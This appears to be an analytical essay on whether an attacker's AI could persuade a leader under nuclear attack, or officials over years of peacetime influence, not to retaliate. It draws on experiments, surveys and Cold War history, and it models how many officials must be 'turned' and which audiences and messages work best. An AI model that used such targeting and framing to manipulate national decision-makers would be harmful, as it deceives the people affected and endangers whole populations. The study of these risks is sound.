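A group of advisers might correct a leader's prejudices against an enemy. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments that tested whether groups correct biases that tend to push people towards conflict. The experiments covered reactive devaluation, which leads people to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, and the intentionality bias, which leads people to assume that someone who caused harm meant to. They also covered people's willingness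 to gamble when every option involves a loss. For example, many people would rather take a two-thirds chance of losing 600 lives than lose 400 for certain, although the average loss is the same.

The researchers found that neither groups of equals nor groups with a leader were significantly less biased than individuals. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people, and slightly more prone to disagreement.

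Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, concluded that groups may be just as likely as individuals to make foreign policy more hawkish. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Joshua Kertzer applied the result to Vladimir Putin, who seemed willing to take greater military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected. Kertzer doubted that group discussion would restrain him.

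If these results carry over to governments, advisers would probably discount an offer for coming from an enemy about as much as an angry leader would, so an attacker's AI could not rely on calm advisers to talk the leader into accepting it. But a group may also be a weaker defence than it seems, because advisers would not necessarily discount the offer more than the leader. An experiment can't reproduce the fear or the differences in rank found in a real government, where contradicting the person in charge can end a career.

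### How many people the attacker would have to turn

The number of people an attacker must persuade depends on who can order a launch. Suppose five people each have a 48 per cent chance of being turned against retaliating. AIs won over that share of opponents on British policy questions, but the figure is only illustrative here, since officials who had just suffered a nuclear attack would surely be harder to persuade.

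If any one of the five can launch, the attacker has to turn all of them, and the chance of that is 0.48^5, or 2.5 per cent. If a launch needs all five, the attacker has to turn only one, and the chance is 1 − 0.52^5, or 96 per cent. If the majority decides, the attacker has to turn at least three:

10 × 0.48³ × 0.52² + 5 × 0.48⁴ × 0.52 + 0.48⁵ ≈ 46 per cent

| Who can launch | Whom the attacker must turn | Chance if the five decide independently | Chance if all five always agree |
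|---|---|---|---|
| One leader alone | That leader | 48% | 48% |
| Any one of the five | All five | 2.5% | 48% |
| A majority | At least three | 46% | 48% |
| Only all five together | At least one | 96% | 48% |

The first row fits a leader with sole authority, such as an American president. The advisers have no vote, but they can still reduce the attacker's chances by controlling access to the leader. If the attacker has to persuade an adviser before the message reaches the leader, the chance of success falls to 0.48 × 0.48, or 23 per cent.

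A collective leadership that votes fits the majority rule. China may formally work this way, but if the other leaders follow Xi, the first row describes it better. Russia could be closer to the last row if, as some specialists think, the president cannot launch without the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. If all three must consent, the attacker would have an 86 per cent chance of turning at least one.

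Predelegation, which gives subordinates advance authority to launch, is the worst case for the attacker if any of several commanders can fire. An AI with an even chance of persuading each of ten such commanders would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of persuading them all. Even an AI that could persuade nine people out of ten would persuade all of a group of five only 59 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance with that group, it would need about a 99 per cent chance with each person. It would also have to reach commanders whose communications the attack might have cut. Predelegation is therefore a strong defence against persuasion, though it carries a risk of accidental war.

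These figures change when people influence one another. In the extreme case, shown in the last column of the table, all five always end up on the same side, and the attacker's chance is 48 per cent under every rule. Saunders describes research on group polarization, the tendency of groups to become more extreme in the direction their members already lean. If discussion led everyone to adopt the initial majority view, the chance of persuading all five would rise from 2.5 to 46 per cent. An attacker who had to persuade everyone would therefore want them to talk to one another, while one who needed only a single holdout would want to keep that person away from the others.

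Approaching more people also increases the risk of discovery. If each of the five had a 10 per cent chance of reporting the contact, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one would.

People with no formal say can still resist a decision to hold fire. Saunders later argued in a book that advisers, legislators and military officials constrain decisions about war more than the public does, according to Stanford FSI's *The Insiders' Game* (2024). In August 1945, Japan's six-member war council split three to three over the terms for surrender, even after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, and Emperor Hirohito decided in favour of peace. On the night of 14 August, officers who refused to accept his decision killed the commander of the Imperial Guard, occupied the palace and searched for the recording of the emperor's surrender speech. The revolt collapsed by morning because senior commanders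 would not join it. Officers like these would be much more dangerous if they could launch nuclear weapons themselves.

### AI advisers as a defence

A threatened leader could also have an AI adviser. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively predicts that the adviser would beat a hostile persuader, because the leader would trust it and the truth would support its case.

An AI adviser could read the enemy's message first and give the leader a plain list of its claims. It could check each claim against radar and satellite data, point out omissions, and notice when apparently independent sources were repeating the same story. It could also answer as fast as the enemy's AI, which would cancel the advantage in speed and volume that let AIs beat expert human debaters. If the leader already intended to retaliate, the adviser would only have to raise enough doubt about the message to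 prevent a change of mind.

Being right may help the adviser less than the essay assumes. In the British experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a true claim has an advantage only if people can see evidence for it. An adviser could provide such evidence about whether a city was still standing, but it would have much less about whether the attacker meant to keep its promise, because it would not know that itself.

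Some true arguments might also favour the attacker. An honest adviser would have to agree with the enemy's AI that retaliation could not bring back the dead. A government could instruct its AI to recommend retaliation regardless, which might strengthen deterrence, but the leader would then have less reason to trust the AI, because it would no longer be arguing for the truth.

Some states would also have much weaker AI than their attackers. According to the essay, Russia would depend on another country, such as China, for advanced models. A stronger AI might find arguments that a weaker one could not fault. If the defender used a publicly available model, the attacker could test messages on a copy and send only those that got past it. But a defender does not need equally good AI for every task. A modest system could still compare a claim with a satellite photograph and remind the leader who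 had sent the claim.

The leader might have no time to consult an AI adviser. A president with less than ten minutes to decide would struggle to read one AI's arguments, let alone another's replies. The adviser could reply with a single line, such as "do not believe this", but the leader would then be choosing whom to trust without checking the argument. There might be more time after a strike, if the adviser's equipment had survived and the leader could reach it. Leaders could also consult the adviser in peacetime to decide what evidence would justify holding fire.

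*Advice and Competence* (2025), a theory paper on how leaders deal with expert agencies, predicts that more competent advisers will give less informative advice in a wide range of circumstances. This may not apply to an AI adviser with no policy aims of its own. But a leader would find it hard to judge advice from a system far more capable than any human expert, much as Saunders's patient cannot judge the doctor. The AI might also be mistaken, or the attacker might have tampered with it, and the leader's trust would then help the attacker.

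The officials who train a dictator's AI adviser and choose what information it receives would be afraid to contradict him. If they could be shot for its answers, they would have a strong reason to make sure it told him what he wanted to hear. The adviser might therefore be less useful than it seems, even though it would not be afraid itself.

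## Whether a leader under nuclear attack can be argued out of striking back

An AI that got its message past the leader's staff could make at least one very good argument against retaliating. Once the enemy has attacked, the threat to retaliate has failed to deter them, and carrying it out will save no one. Strategists and philosophers have discussed this argument since the early Cold War, and many think it is correct.

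### The argument for holding fire

The full argument has five premises:

1. The point of threatening to retaliate was to prevent an attack, and the attack has happened.
2. Retaliating cannot bring back the dead or stop warheads that have already landed.
3. It would kill millions of people, most of whom had no say in the attack.
4. It would bring more strikes on the survivors, whereas the enemy will stop if nobody fires back.
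5. Nobody should kill millions of people unless it protects someone.

A leader who accepts all five premises should hold fire. The second is undeniable, and few people would dispute the third. The first is too narrow, because retaliation might also deter the enemy from attacking again or discourage other states that are watching. It might also save lives by destroying missiles the enemy has not yet fired, which is one reason American war plans have long included the enemy's weapons among their targets. The fourth premise depends on the attacker's promise to stop. People who think wrongdoers deserve punishment even if it does no good will reject the fifth, although most people in a bombed city would not be wrongdoers.

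Thomas Schelling, the economist who proposed the hotline, saw that a government's threats will not prevent an attack if everyone expects the government to accept this argument afterward. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he explored how a government might gain by binding itself in advance to do something it would later have no reason to do.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose a country values peace at 100, being attacked and not retaliating at 30, and being attacked and retaliating at 0, because retaliating brings more strikes. The chance of an attack is 20 per cent if the enemy expects no retaliation and 1 per cent if it expects retaliation.

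| The country's policy | Chance of attack | Value if attacked | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly promise not to retaliate | 20% | 30 | 86 |
| Sincerely intend to retaliate | 1% | 0 | 99 |
| Pretend to intend it, but hold fire | 1% | 30 | 99.3 |

Before any attack, sincerely intending to retaliate is much better than promising not to. But if the attack comes anyway, the leader gets a payoff of 30 for holding fire and 0 for retaliating. Bluffing has the best average payoff if nobody sees through it, so a leader who has privately decided to hold fire has every reason to threaten retaliation.

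The American philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. He also thought that a rational and decent person would struggle to form such an intention. His "toxin puzzle" of 1983 shows why. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. Whether you get the money is settled before it is time to drink, so by then you will have no reason to drink the toxin. Since you know this in advance, you can't sincerely intend to drink it. A leader who accepts the five premises is in much the same position and may only be able to pretend to intend to retaliate.

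David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, took the other side in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out, even after the threat has failed. People who abandon a plan as soon as it stops benefiting them can never get the benefits of being known to stick to it. The obvious objection is that those benefits came from what the enemy believed before the attack, and nothing the leader does afterwards can change that. Gauthier changed his mind about failed threats in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He still thought it rational to keep a promise that leaves you better off than if you had never made it. But he no longer thought it rational to carry out a failed threat, because doing so usually leaves you worse off than if you had never made the threat.

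The philosophy therefore mostly favours the persuader, but a superhuman persuader could add only so much to an argument that is already published and that an adviser could explain in a minute. If hearing it were enough to stop most leaders from retaliating, nuclear deterrence would have been weak for decades. An AI might still be better than an adviser at getting a leader to act on the argument, especially a leader who already half accepts it. What has happened to the country determines how much of the argument a leader has reason to accept.

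### When the attack may not be real

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow where Soviet officers monitored a new system of early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. He also said he had been far from certain. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

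Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his commanders might have reached the same conclusion without him. But his reasons are still instructive. He doubted that there was an attack without anyone persuading him, and none of his reasons concerned whether retaliation would be worthwhile.

The American adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski came closer to recommending a launch. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recounts that an aide woke Brzezinski one night to say the Soviet Union had fired 220 missiles, then called back to correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was about to phone President Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Someone had loaded a training exercise into the computers. Brzezinski changed his mind within seconds because of evidence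 from his own side's instruments.

A government falsely suspected of attacking could point to such evidence, but an attacker would want to raise the same doubts about a real attack. Petrov's reasons show how difficult that would be. The attacker would have to fire very few missiles or keep them off the radars, and a handful would leave most of the victim's weapons intact. If it fired hundreds, the radars would confirm the attack within minutes, and an AI that still called it a false alarm would be contradicting what the leader's officers could see.

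### After a limited strike

The claim that retaliation saves no one is weakest when an enemy destroys one military base and then stops, because the attacked country still has nearly everything to lose. Retaliating might protect its cities by showing the enemy that another strike would bring more retaliation, but it might also start the exchange that destroys them. A persuader would do better to argue that nobody can control what happens after a nuclear reply than to argue that a reply would be pointless.

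The National Security Council staged a war game during Barack Obama's presidency in which American officials disagreed about whether to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes it in *The Bomb* (2020), a history of American nuclear planning. In the scenario, Russia invades a Baltic country, begins to lose, and fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO forces. A group of deputies met first, and Colin Kahl, Vice-President Biden's national security adviser, argued that the United States could rally the whole world against Russia if it did not use nuclear weapons itself. The group chose to continue with conventional forces. When cabinet-level officials considered the same scenario, they decided that the United States had to reply with a nuclear weapon, and they aimed it at Belarus, which had played no part in the attack.

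Kahl's success shows that one person with a good argument can move a room of officials towards restraint after a nuclear strike, at least in a simulation, where nobody has died. But he was a trusted colleague, and the more senior group still chose nuclear retaliation.

Many who favour a nuclear reply worry about reputation. If a state leaves a nuclear strike unanswered, its enemies may expect it to do the same next time, and its allies may stop relying on it. An AI could cite *Calculating Credibility* (2005), in which the political scientist Daryl Press argues that leaders judge an opponent's threats mainly by its present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it backed down in the past. Other scholars disagree, and leaders often act as if reputation matters a great deal. An AI might also suggest a heavy conventional reply, which would protect much of the country's reputation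 without nuclear weapons.

That could be a real but limited success for the attacker. The victim would still have its whole nuclear force and good reasons to use it if the attacker struck again.

### After an all-out strike

If the enemy has destroyed most of the country, reputation hardly matters and there is little left to protect, so the argument that retaliation saves no one is close to true. For the same reason, the attacker's warnings of further strikes would do little to dissuade the leader. An AI would have to appeal mainly to the leader's concern for strangers, including people in the country that has just killed the leader's own citizens.

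It could add an argument about the survivors. Smoke from burning cities might block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world, an effect called nuclear winter. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, cites an estimate that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years. Scientists dispute how severe the effect would be. But if the estimate is roughly right, retaliating would save no one and would deepen the famine for the leader's own people. This is one of the strongest arguments for restraint, although it would sound grotesque coming from a government that had just set the leader's cities on fire.

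A desire for revenge might make arguments against striking back irrelevant. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, agree that a second strike cannot undo the damage of the first, and conclude that people find the threat of one believable because they understand revenge. In their account, people want revenge because they expect it to feel good, not because they calculate that it will prevent future attacks. Expecting that pleasure distorts how they weigh harms and benefits. This distortion was useful to our ancestors, because enemies would hesitate to attack someone known to hit back whatever the consequences. Chimpanzees and bonobos also retaliate, which suggests that the tendency is at least five million years old.

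McDermott and colleagues distinguish revenge from negative reciprocity, a cooler and more proportionate wish to repay harm with harm. A leader who means to teach the enemy a lesson might listen to evidence that the lesson would not work, but one who wants revenge can agree that retaliation is futile and still want it just as much.

The evidence that people want revenge is much stronger than the evidence that they always take it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb any Soviet anti-aircraft site that shot down an American plane. When a missile killed the pilot of a U-2 spy plane on 27 October, Kennedy decided to wait. One death is a much smaller provocation than the loss of a city, but his restraint shows that a leader can resist hitting back even after planning to.

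Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, emphasise that people vary greatly in this kind of self-control. Unless a state has built a machine that retaliates automatically, someone must consciously choose to use nuclear weapons, even after an attack so terrible that everyone assumes there will be a reply. Only some leaders would master their anger. The attacker cannot be sure in advance how a particular leader would react, and the leader may not know either, since no leader has been in that position.

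Delay might help the persuader, because anger usually subsides and a leader with surviving submarines does not have to decide in the first hour. But the reason for the anger would remain, and the leader would be learning more about how many people had died.

### When the demand would end the regime

A leader might also face an ultimatum before anyone has fired, such as a demand to give up power or disarm completely. The argument that retaliation saves no one rests on the premise that deterrence has failed, and in that situation it has not. The threat to retaliate may be the only thing keeping the leader in office, or alive. North Korean officials have repeatedly cited Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and was killed by rebels in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces.

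An AI could still point out that the leader would have no reason to carry out the threat once a war had begun. Schelling explained why this argument may not be enough. In his analogy, as Pauly and McDermott retell it, two mountaineers are chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But either can step closer to the edge, or dance on the loose gravel, until the other gives in rather than risk a fall. A leader can likewise raise the risk of war without being willing to start one deliberately. The side that cares more tends to win such a contest, and a leader facing the end of the regime has about as much at stake as anyone could.

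Pauly and McDermott add that the danger comes from leaders as well as from accidents. Each side knows that the other's leader might be humiliated or frightened into a choice that makes no sense. An AI that calmed the weaker side's leader would therefore remove some of the risk that protects that side. Calming the leader before an attack seems a more promising use of persuasion than trying to win them over after one, but the leader would have a strong reason to stay angry, or at least to appear angry.

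Offering a leader something in return for a concession could backfire, as such offers sometimes did in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007). The researchers surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of them opposed to compromise on issues such as land, Jerusalem or the refugees' right to return. They classed 46 per cent of the settlers and 54 per cent of the students as moral absolutists, people who hold the issue as a sacred value and would never trade it for peace, however great the benefit to their people.

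Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. For example, some settlers read a deal in which Israel gave up 99 per cent of the West Bank. Others read the same deal with an American payment to Israel of a billion dollars a year for 100 years. The third version included no money, but the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

Adding money or another practical benefit to the deal reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. When the deal had the enemy sacrifice something sacred, the odds that absolutist settlers would strongly support a violent response fell by about three-quarters, and the odds that absolutist Palestinian students would react with intense anger and disgust fell by roughly half.

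An attacker that offered to pay for reconstruction might therefore enrage a leader who saw avenging the dead as a sacred duty. An AI might know to propose an apology or a painful symbolic concession instead. But Ginges and colleagues found that these gestures did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work. If leaders react the same way, a well-chosen gesture could reduce their fury without reducing their distrust of the attacker.

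Nobody has tested whether leaders hold retaliation as a sacred value, but Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found in 2009 that a small minority of Iranians treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred. Economic offers made these people more opposed to giving it up.

Japan, the only country ever attacked with nuclear weapons, accepted terms that came close to requiring the end of its regime. On 10 August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, it offered to surrender if the emperor could keep his powers as sovereign. The United States replied that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their own form of government. The reply did not promise that the emperor would keep his powers, but it left enough hope for the throne that Emperor Hirohito accepted it.

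Careful wording about something sacred may have helped end the war with Japan, which is an encouraging precedent for persuasion. But Japan's navy and most of its large cities were already in ruins, and historians still argue over whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack mattered more. Hirohito was deciding whether to continue a war he was losing, and he had no nuclear-armed submarines that could destroy the enemy's cities in return.

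### What surveys show about using nuclear weapons first

Researchers can't observe leaders under nuclear attack, so they ask people to imagine nuclear crises. Most of these experiments concern first use, meaning a nuclear strike on an enemy that has not used nuclear weapons. They show which arguments and circumstances change people's minds, but they may be a poor guide to retaliation.

Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveyed 2,957 Americans about an imaginary war that began when Iran attacked the United States. The United States was going to win the ground war but would lose soldiers. Participants could continue the ground war or end it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians was 13.8 per cent when the scenario did not mention American deaths. It reached 50 per cent when the ground war would kill 40,000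 American troops. For a strike that would kill 2 million civilians, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent.

The researchers also measured how punitive people were by asking about topics such as the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive third or so were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as the least punitive. But even among the most punitive, no more than 20 per cent supported a strike when the scenario did not mention American deaths.

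Most people who chose a nuclear strike seem to have wanted to protect their own side, and a wish to punish was rarely enough by itself. Scientific American reported that women, who supported nuclear strikes more often than men, said they felt more protective of the troops. The protective motive is somewhat encouraging for a persuader, because a leader who mainly wanted to protect people might accept that retaliation would protect nobody. However, Iran had not killed millions of Americans in this scenario, and the wish to punish could be much stronger if it had.

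Adding a smaller strike to the options also made people more likely to choose a strike. Among participants who could initially choose only the ground war or the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6 per cent chose the strike. After the researchers added the strike that would kill 100,000, 40 per cent chose one of the two strikes. The smaller one looked acceptable next to the larger one, and one participant compared it to a bargain. An enemy's AI would normally have no control over which plans the generals bring to a leader, and it could make a strike more likely by suggesting a small reply as an alternative to a large one.

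Arguments against nuclear use often lose their effect once people hear the other side. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) gave Americans messages about whether nuclear use was legal, whether it would work militarily, and whether it would set a precedent. They also showed people opposing messages, as a real debate would. Most messages had modest effects, which Valentino described as "largely washed out by counterarguments" in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. But a warning that American nuclear use would make enemies more likely to use nuclear weapons in future reduced support for nuclear use the most, and it kept working when people heard the other side.

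After a nuclear attack, a persuader could not warn the leader against setting a precedent, because the attacker would already have set it. Sagan and Valentino think an effective message must tell people something new, bear on what they care about, and survive counterarguments. The claim that retaliation saves no one would probably bear on what the leader cares about. But it would not be new to a leader who had thought about nuclear weapons at all, and the leader's generals would have counterarguments ready.

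Information about what nuclear weapons do to people can also reduce support for using them. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) summarises an experiment by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells in which vivid descriptions of this harm reduced Americans' support, as did an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation.

Officials seem less willing than the public to use nuclear weapons. In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran parallel experiments on the American public and on military officers and strategists, and found the officers and strategists significantly more reluctant. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or thought about them more, gave answers closer to those of the officers and strategists. Surveys of ordinary people may therefore exaggerate how readily a government would start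 a nuclear war. But officials may be less reluctant to retaliate, because some of their reluctance may come from knowing that nuclear use invites nuclear retaliation, and retaliation is the part of their job they have prepared for most.

### What surveys show about retaliating

*Testing the Firebreak*, an experiment in India and Pakistan, shows how much a nuclear attack can change people's answers. *Testing the Firebreak* (2026) takes its name from the barrier between conventional and nuclear war. In early 2023, interviewers visited 2,000 Pakistani adults at home and phoned 4,155 Indian adults. Each heard about a fight over Kashmir in which the other country bombed a rural military base in their own. The bomb was either conventional or a small nuclear weapon, but it killed the same number of people in both versions. Participants then chose a reply. Pakistanis who could choose from three kinds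 answered roughly as follows:

| Preferred reply | After a conventional strike | After a small nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 51% | 24% |
| Small nuclear weapon | 38% | 45% |
| Large nuclear weapon | 12% | 31% |

The share who wanted a nuclear reply rose from half after a conventional strike to about three-quarters after a nuclear one, although the nuclear strike had killed no more people. The type of bomb made much less difference to Indians, around 70 per cent of whom wanted a nuclear reply in either case. The figures leave out people who could not remember which kind of bomb the enemy had used.

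Participants had no option to hold fire, so the experiment cannot show how many would have preferred it. It does show that people who have to retaliate after an enemy uses a nuclear weapon often want to use nuclear weapons themselves.

Some participants also heard vivid details about fireballs and radiation. In India, these details raised the share preferring a conventional reply by about five percentage points, but only when Pakistan's strike had been conventional. They had no similar effect in Pakistan. They did moderate the replies of people who felt much warmer towards their compatriots than towards the enemy's citizens, and who were otherwise the most willing to use large nuclear weapons. A persuader might find this group worth targeting, but its members still wanted to retaliate. Some participants chose a small nuclear weapon to take revenge on the enemy's army and not its civilians,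 which would still be a failure for an attacker hoping to escape retaliation altogether.

Ingram reports a poll in which participants could reject every form of attack. In January 2023, 3,000 people in Britain and the United States read that Russia had exploded three nuclear weapons over largely rural parts of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000. Fewer than one in five supported a nuclear strike on Russia, while about four in five supported much tougher sanctions. Among the half who had first spent a minute looking at graphics about nuclear winter, about 18 per cent supported a nuclear strike, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

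The poll's summary emphasises a drop of one-third among people who voted for the governing parties, but those are small subgroups. The overall difference is about three points, and the two countries' results have to be combined before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The attack was also on another country, so the British and American participants could support restraint without leaving their own dead unavenged.

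Officials may pay less attention to public opinion when deciding whether to retaliate. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) presented three hypothetical crises to British members of parliament and to government employees in policy roles in Britain and the United States, varying the reported level of public support for a nuclear strike. When Iran had used chemical weapons, officials who read that the public favoured a strike were more willing to endorse one. When North Korea had made a nuclear attack, public opinion still influenced British government employees but had no statistically significant effect on their American counterparts or on members of parliament, according to Peace Research Centre Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

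Lauren Sukin suggested in the University of Oxford's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making* that strategy and military doctrine may drive decisions once someone has broken the taboo on nuclear weapons. If so, an AI would gain little from turning the public against retaliation during a crisis, and would have to argue about strategy with people who have spent their careers on it. But failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none, and few studies can recruit large numbers of legislators and officials.

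Sukin and Seitz, in *How to End a Nuclear War*, designed a survey that comes closer to a leader's choice. American adults read about conventional or nuclear attacks on the United States that hit ordinary military bases, nuclear facilities or civilian targets. They then say whether they would rather make concessions or retaliate, and explain why. The survey also records their emotions, so it can test whether anger goes with a wish to retaliate and fear with a wish to concede. This matters because a persuader might do better by frightening a leader than by reasoning with one.

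Even this design leaves out most of what would make the decision hard. Participants know that nobody has died, that they have no power to launch anything, and that the survey will be over in a few minutes. In a real attack, some who sounded vengeful might shrink from killing a million people, while others who chose restraint might feel very differently after losing their families.

James Callaghan, British prime minister in the late 1970s, later said he would have given the order to retaliate if it had become necessary, but could never have forgiven himself if he had survived. Denis Healey, who as defence secretary in the 1960s was among those who might have had to decide if the prime minister was dead, said he would have found it very difficult to agree to use nuclear weapons. An AI might have persuaded Healey, who was already reluctant, to hold fire. It would have had little new to tell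 Callaghan, who already felt the moral force of the case against retaliating and expected to retaliate anyway.

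## Persuasion spread over years before any crisis

James Callaghan and Denis Healey both thought about retaliation in peacetime, when a persuader could have spent years trying to influence them. A state that started that early would avoid most of the obstacles it would face in a crisis. It could reach a rival's officials through books, conferences and colleagues instead of a hotline, and hide its role in what they read. It could also try another argument whenever one failed, so the survival of its own cities would not depend on any single message.

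The state would try to convince the rival's elite, before any confrontation, that resistance was futile or that a concession would do no harm. It would then make only demands that seemed too small to justify nuclear use. Thomas Schelling compared this tactic to a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little. No single step seems worth punishing, and before long his parents are only telling him not to swim out of sight.

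The two beliefs are in tension, though, because looking stronger makes a state seem more futile to resist but also gives its rival more reason to fear what will follow a concession.

### The Taiwan example

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the essay that proposes this route, imagines the United States using a large lead in AI to push for Taiwan's independence from China. Its plan combines several kinds of pressure:

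| What the United States does | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|
| Gradually builds conventional forces that China cannot match | Military |
| Sabotages Chinese industry and military research in ways it can deny | Physical and economic |
| Spreads propaganda until China's elite agree that a war over Taiwan would end in an embarrassing defeat | Persuasion |
| Demands concessions one at a time, with its superior forces in the background | Coercion |
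| Uses the time it gains to widen its lead, then demands more | Military and economic |

The essay does not list the individual concessions, but they might start with larger arms sales to Taiwan and more official visits, then move to a defence treaty and finally to diplomatic recognition.

Only the propaganda counts as persuasion here, and it may add little to the rest. If American forces really were overwhelming, Chinese officers could see that by counting ships and aircraft. The propaganda would matter more if the American advantage were smaller than it looked, but then its claim would be false, and China's armed forces are well placed to check it. An AI would do better with questions that Chinese officers can't settle with satellite images, such as whether the American public would accept heavy losses.

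Even if China's elite became convinced they would lose a conventional war, they might not give in. NATO spent much of the Cold War expecting to lose a conventional war in Europe, and responded by threatening to use nuclear weapons first. China has promised never to use them first, but it could change its policy or build more warheads. Successful propaganda about China's conventional weakness might therefore leave the United States facing a more dangerous nuclear rival.

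### Why nobody knows which demand will be too much

A leader might tolerate a great deal, as the essay admits, or react violently to something minor. The Cuban missile crisis shows how arbitrary the limit can be. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the Soviet missiles in Cuba made little difference to the military balance. But Kennedy had publicly warned in September 1962 that he would not accept offensive missiles there. On the first day of the crisis, he told his advisers that he should have said in September that he didn't care. Khrushchev could hardly have worked out Kennedy's limit when he decided to send the missiles that spring, because Kennedy had not yet set it.

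Concessions can also make leaders less willing to concede more. Britain and France let Hitler remilitarise the Rhineland, absorb Austria and take part of Czechoslovakia. They then went to war over Poland in September 1939, although they could do little to defend it. Hitler seems to have expected them to back down again, but they had learned from the earlier concessions that he would not stop.

If each demand carries a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, independently of the others, the total risk after 20 demands is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. A state pursuing a series of small gains could therefore take on a total risk that it would never accept for a single large one.

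Whether small demands are safer for the attacker than one large demand depends on how the leader judges them. A leader who compares each demand with the situation the day before may never find one worth fighting over, while one who adds up the losses will reach the same breaking point however small each demand is. Even then, the attacker might see warning signs and stop in time. An AI could help the attacker by keeping the leader's attention on the latest demand, but anyone in the rival government could counter this by listing everything the country had given up in ten years.

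Taiwan's independence is a strange example of a demand below the nuclear threshold. A 2005 Chinese law requires the state to use "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, and China has reacted strongly to much smaller steps. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022, China fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea. The law and the missile launches make it hard to believe that China's leaders would see independence as a minor matter, though neither shows that China would use nuclear weapons.

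### A campaign that agreed with the hardliners

Slow persuasion has worked on committed people at least once, in a small Israeli city in the autumn of 2015. Boaz Hameiri, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, led a six-week campaign aimed at the city's roughly 25,000 residents, most of them right-wing and religious. His team used "paradoxical thinking", presenting people with an exaggerated version of what they already believe until it starts to look absurd. The researchers used short videos, billboards, T-shirts and balloons to claim that Israel could not do without its conflict with the Palestinians, rather than telling residents they were wrong about it. *Paradoxical thinking intervention can moderate attitudes in violent times* (Bownds, 2016) reproduces the messages, including a video that said Israel would have had no heroes without the conflict and ended, "For the heroes, we probably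 need the conflict."

The team surveyed 215 residents before and after the campaign, along with 320 similar people who lived elsewhere, and did not tell them that the questions had anything to do with it. A wave of knife attacks on Israelis began during the campaign, which might have been expected to harden opinions. Yet hawkish residents became less attached to beliefs that sustain the conflict. They also supported aggressive policies less, and conciliatory ones more, than hawks who had not seen the campaign, as Jacobs reported in *Can Paradoxical Thinking Promote Peace?*

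People check messages for conflicts with what they believe, so a persuader whose message agrees with them is less likely to raise suspicion. A foreign AI could write such messages in the voice of a local patriot.

However, the experiment is weaker evidence than its results suggest. All the residents who saw the campaign lived in one city, so a local event during those weeks could have shifted their opinions in the same direction. Some hawks may also have wanted a deal because they were tired of the violence, although the attacks affected the comparison group too. A later study, *The paradoxical brain*, found that paradoxical messages changed how people's brains processed stories about the conflict, but also made them feel that their identity was under greater threat. People who feel threatened could well become harder to persuade later.

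The method would also be difficult to use on China's leadership. If a billboard in Beijing suggested that the party needs enemies, the authorities would remove it in less than six weeks.

### Scientists who influenced Soviet arms policy

Foreigners had more direct influence on the elite of a nuclear state during the Cold War. Jeremy Stone, who later ran the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty limiting missile defences, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms control advisers*. The two superpowers signed one in 1972. Later discussions between American and Soviet scientists helped persuade Moscow to stop testing anti-satellite weapons in August 1983, according to another Physics Today article.

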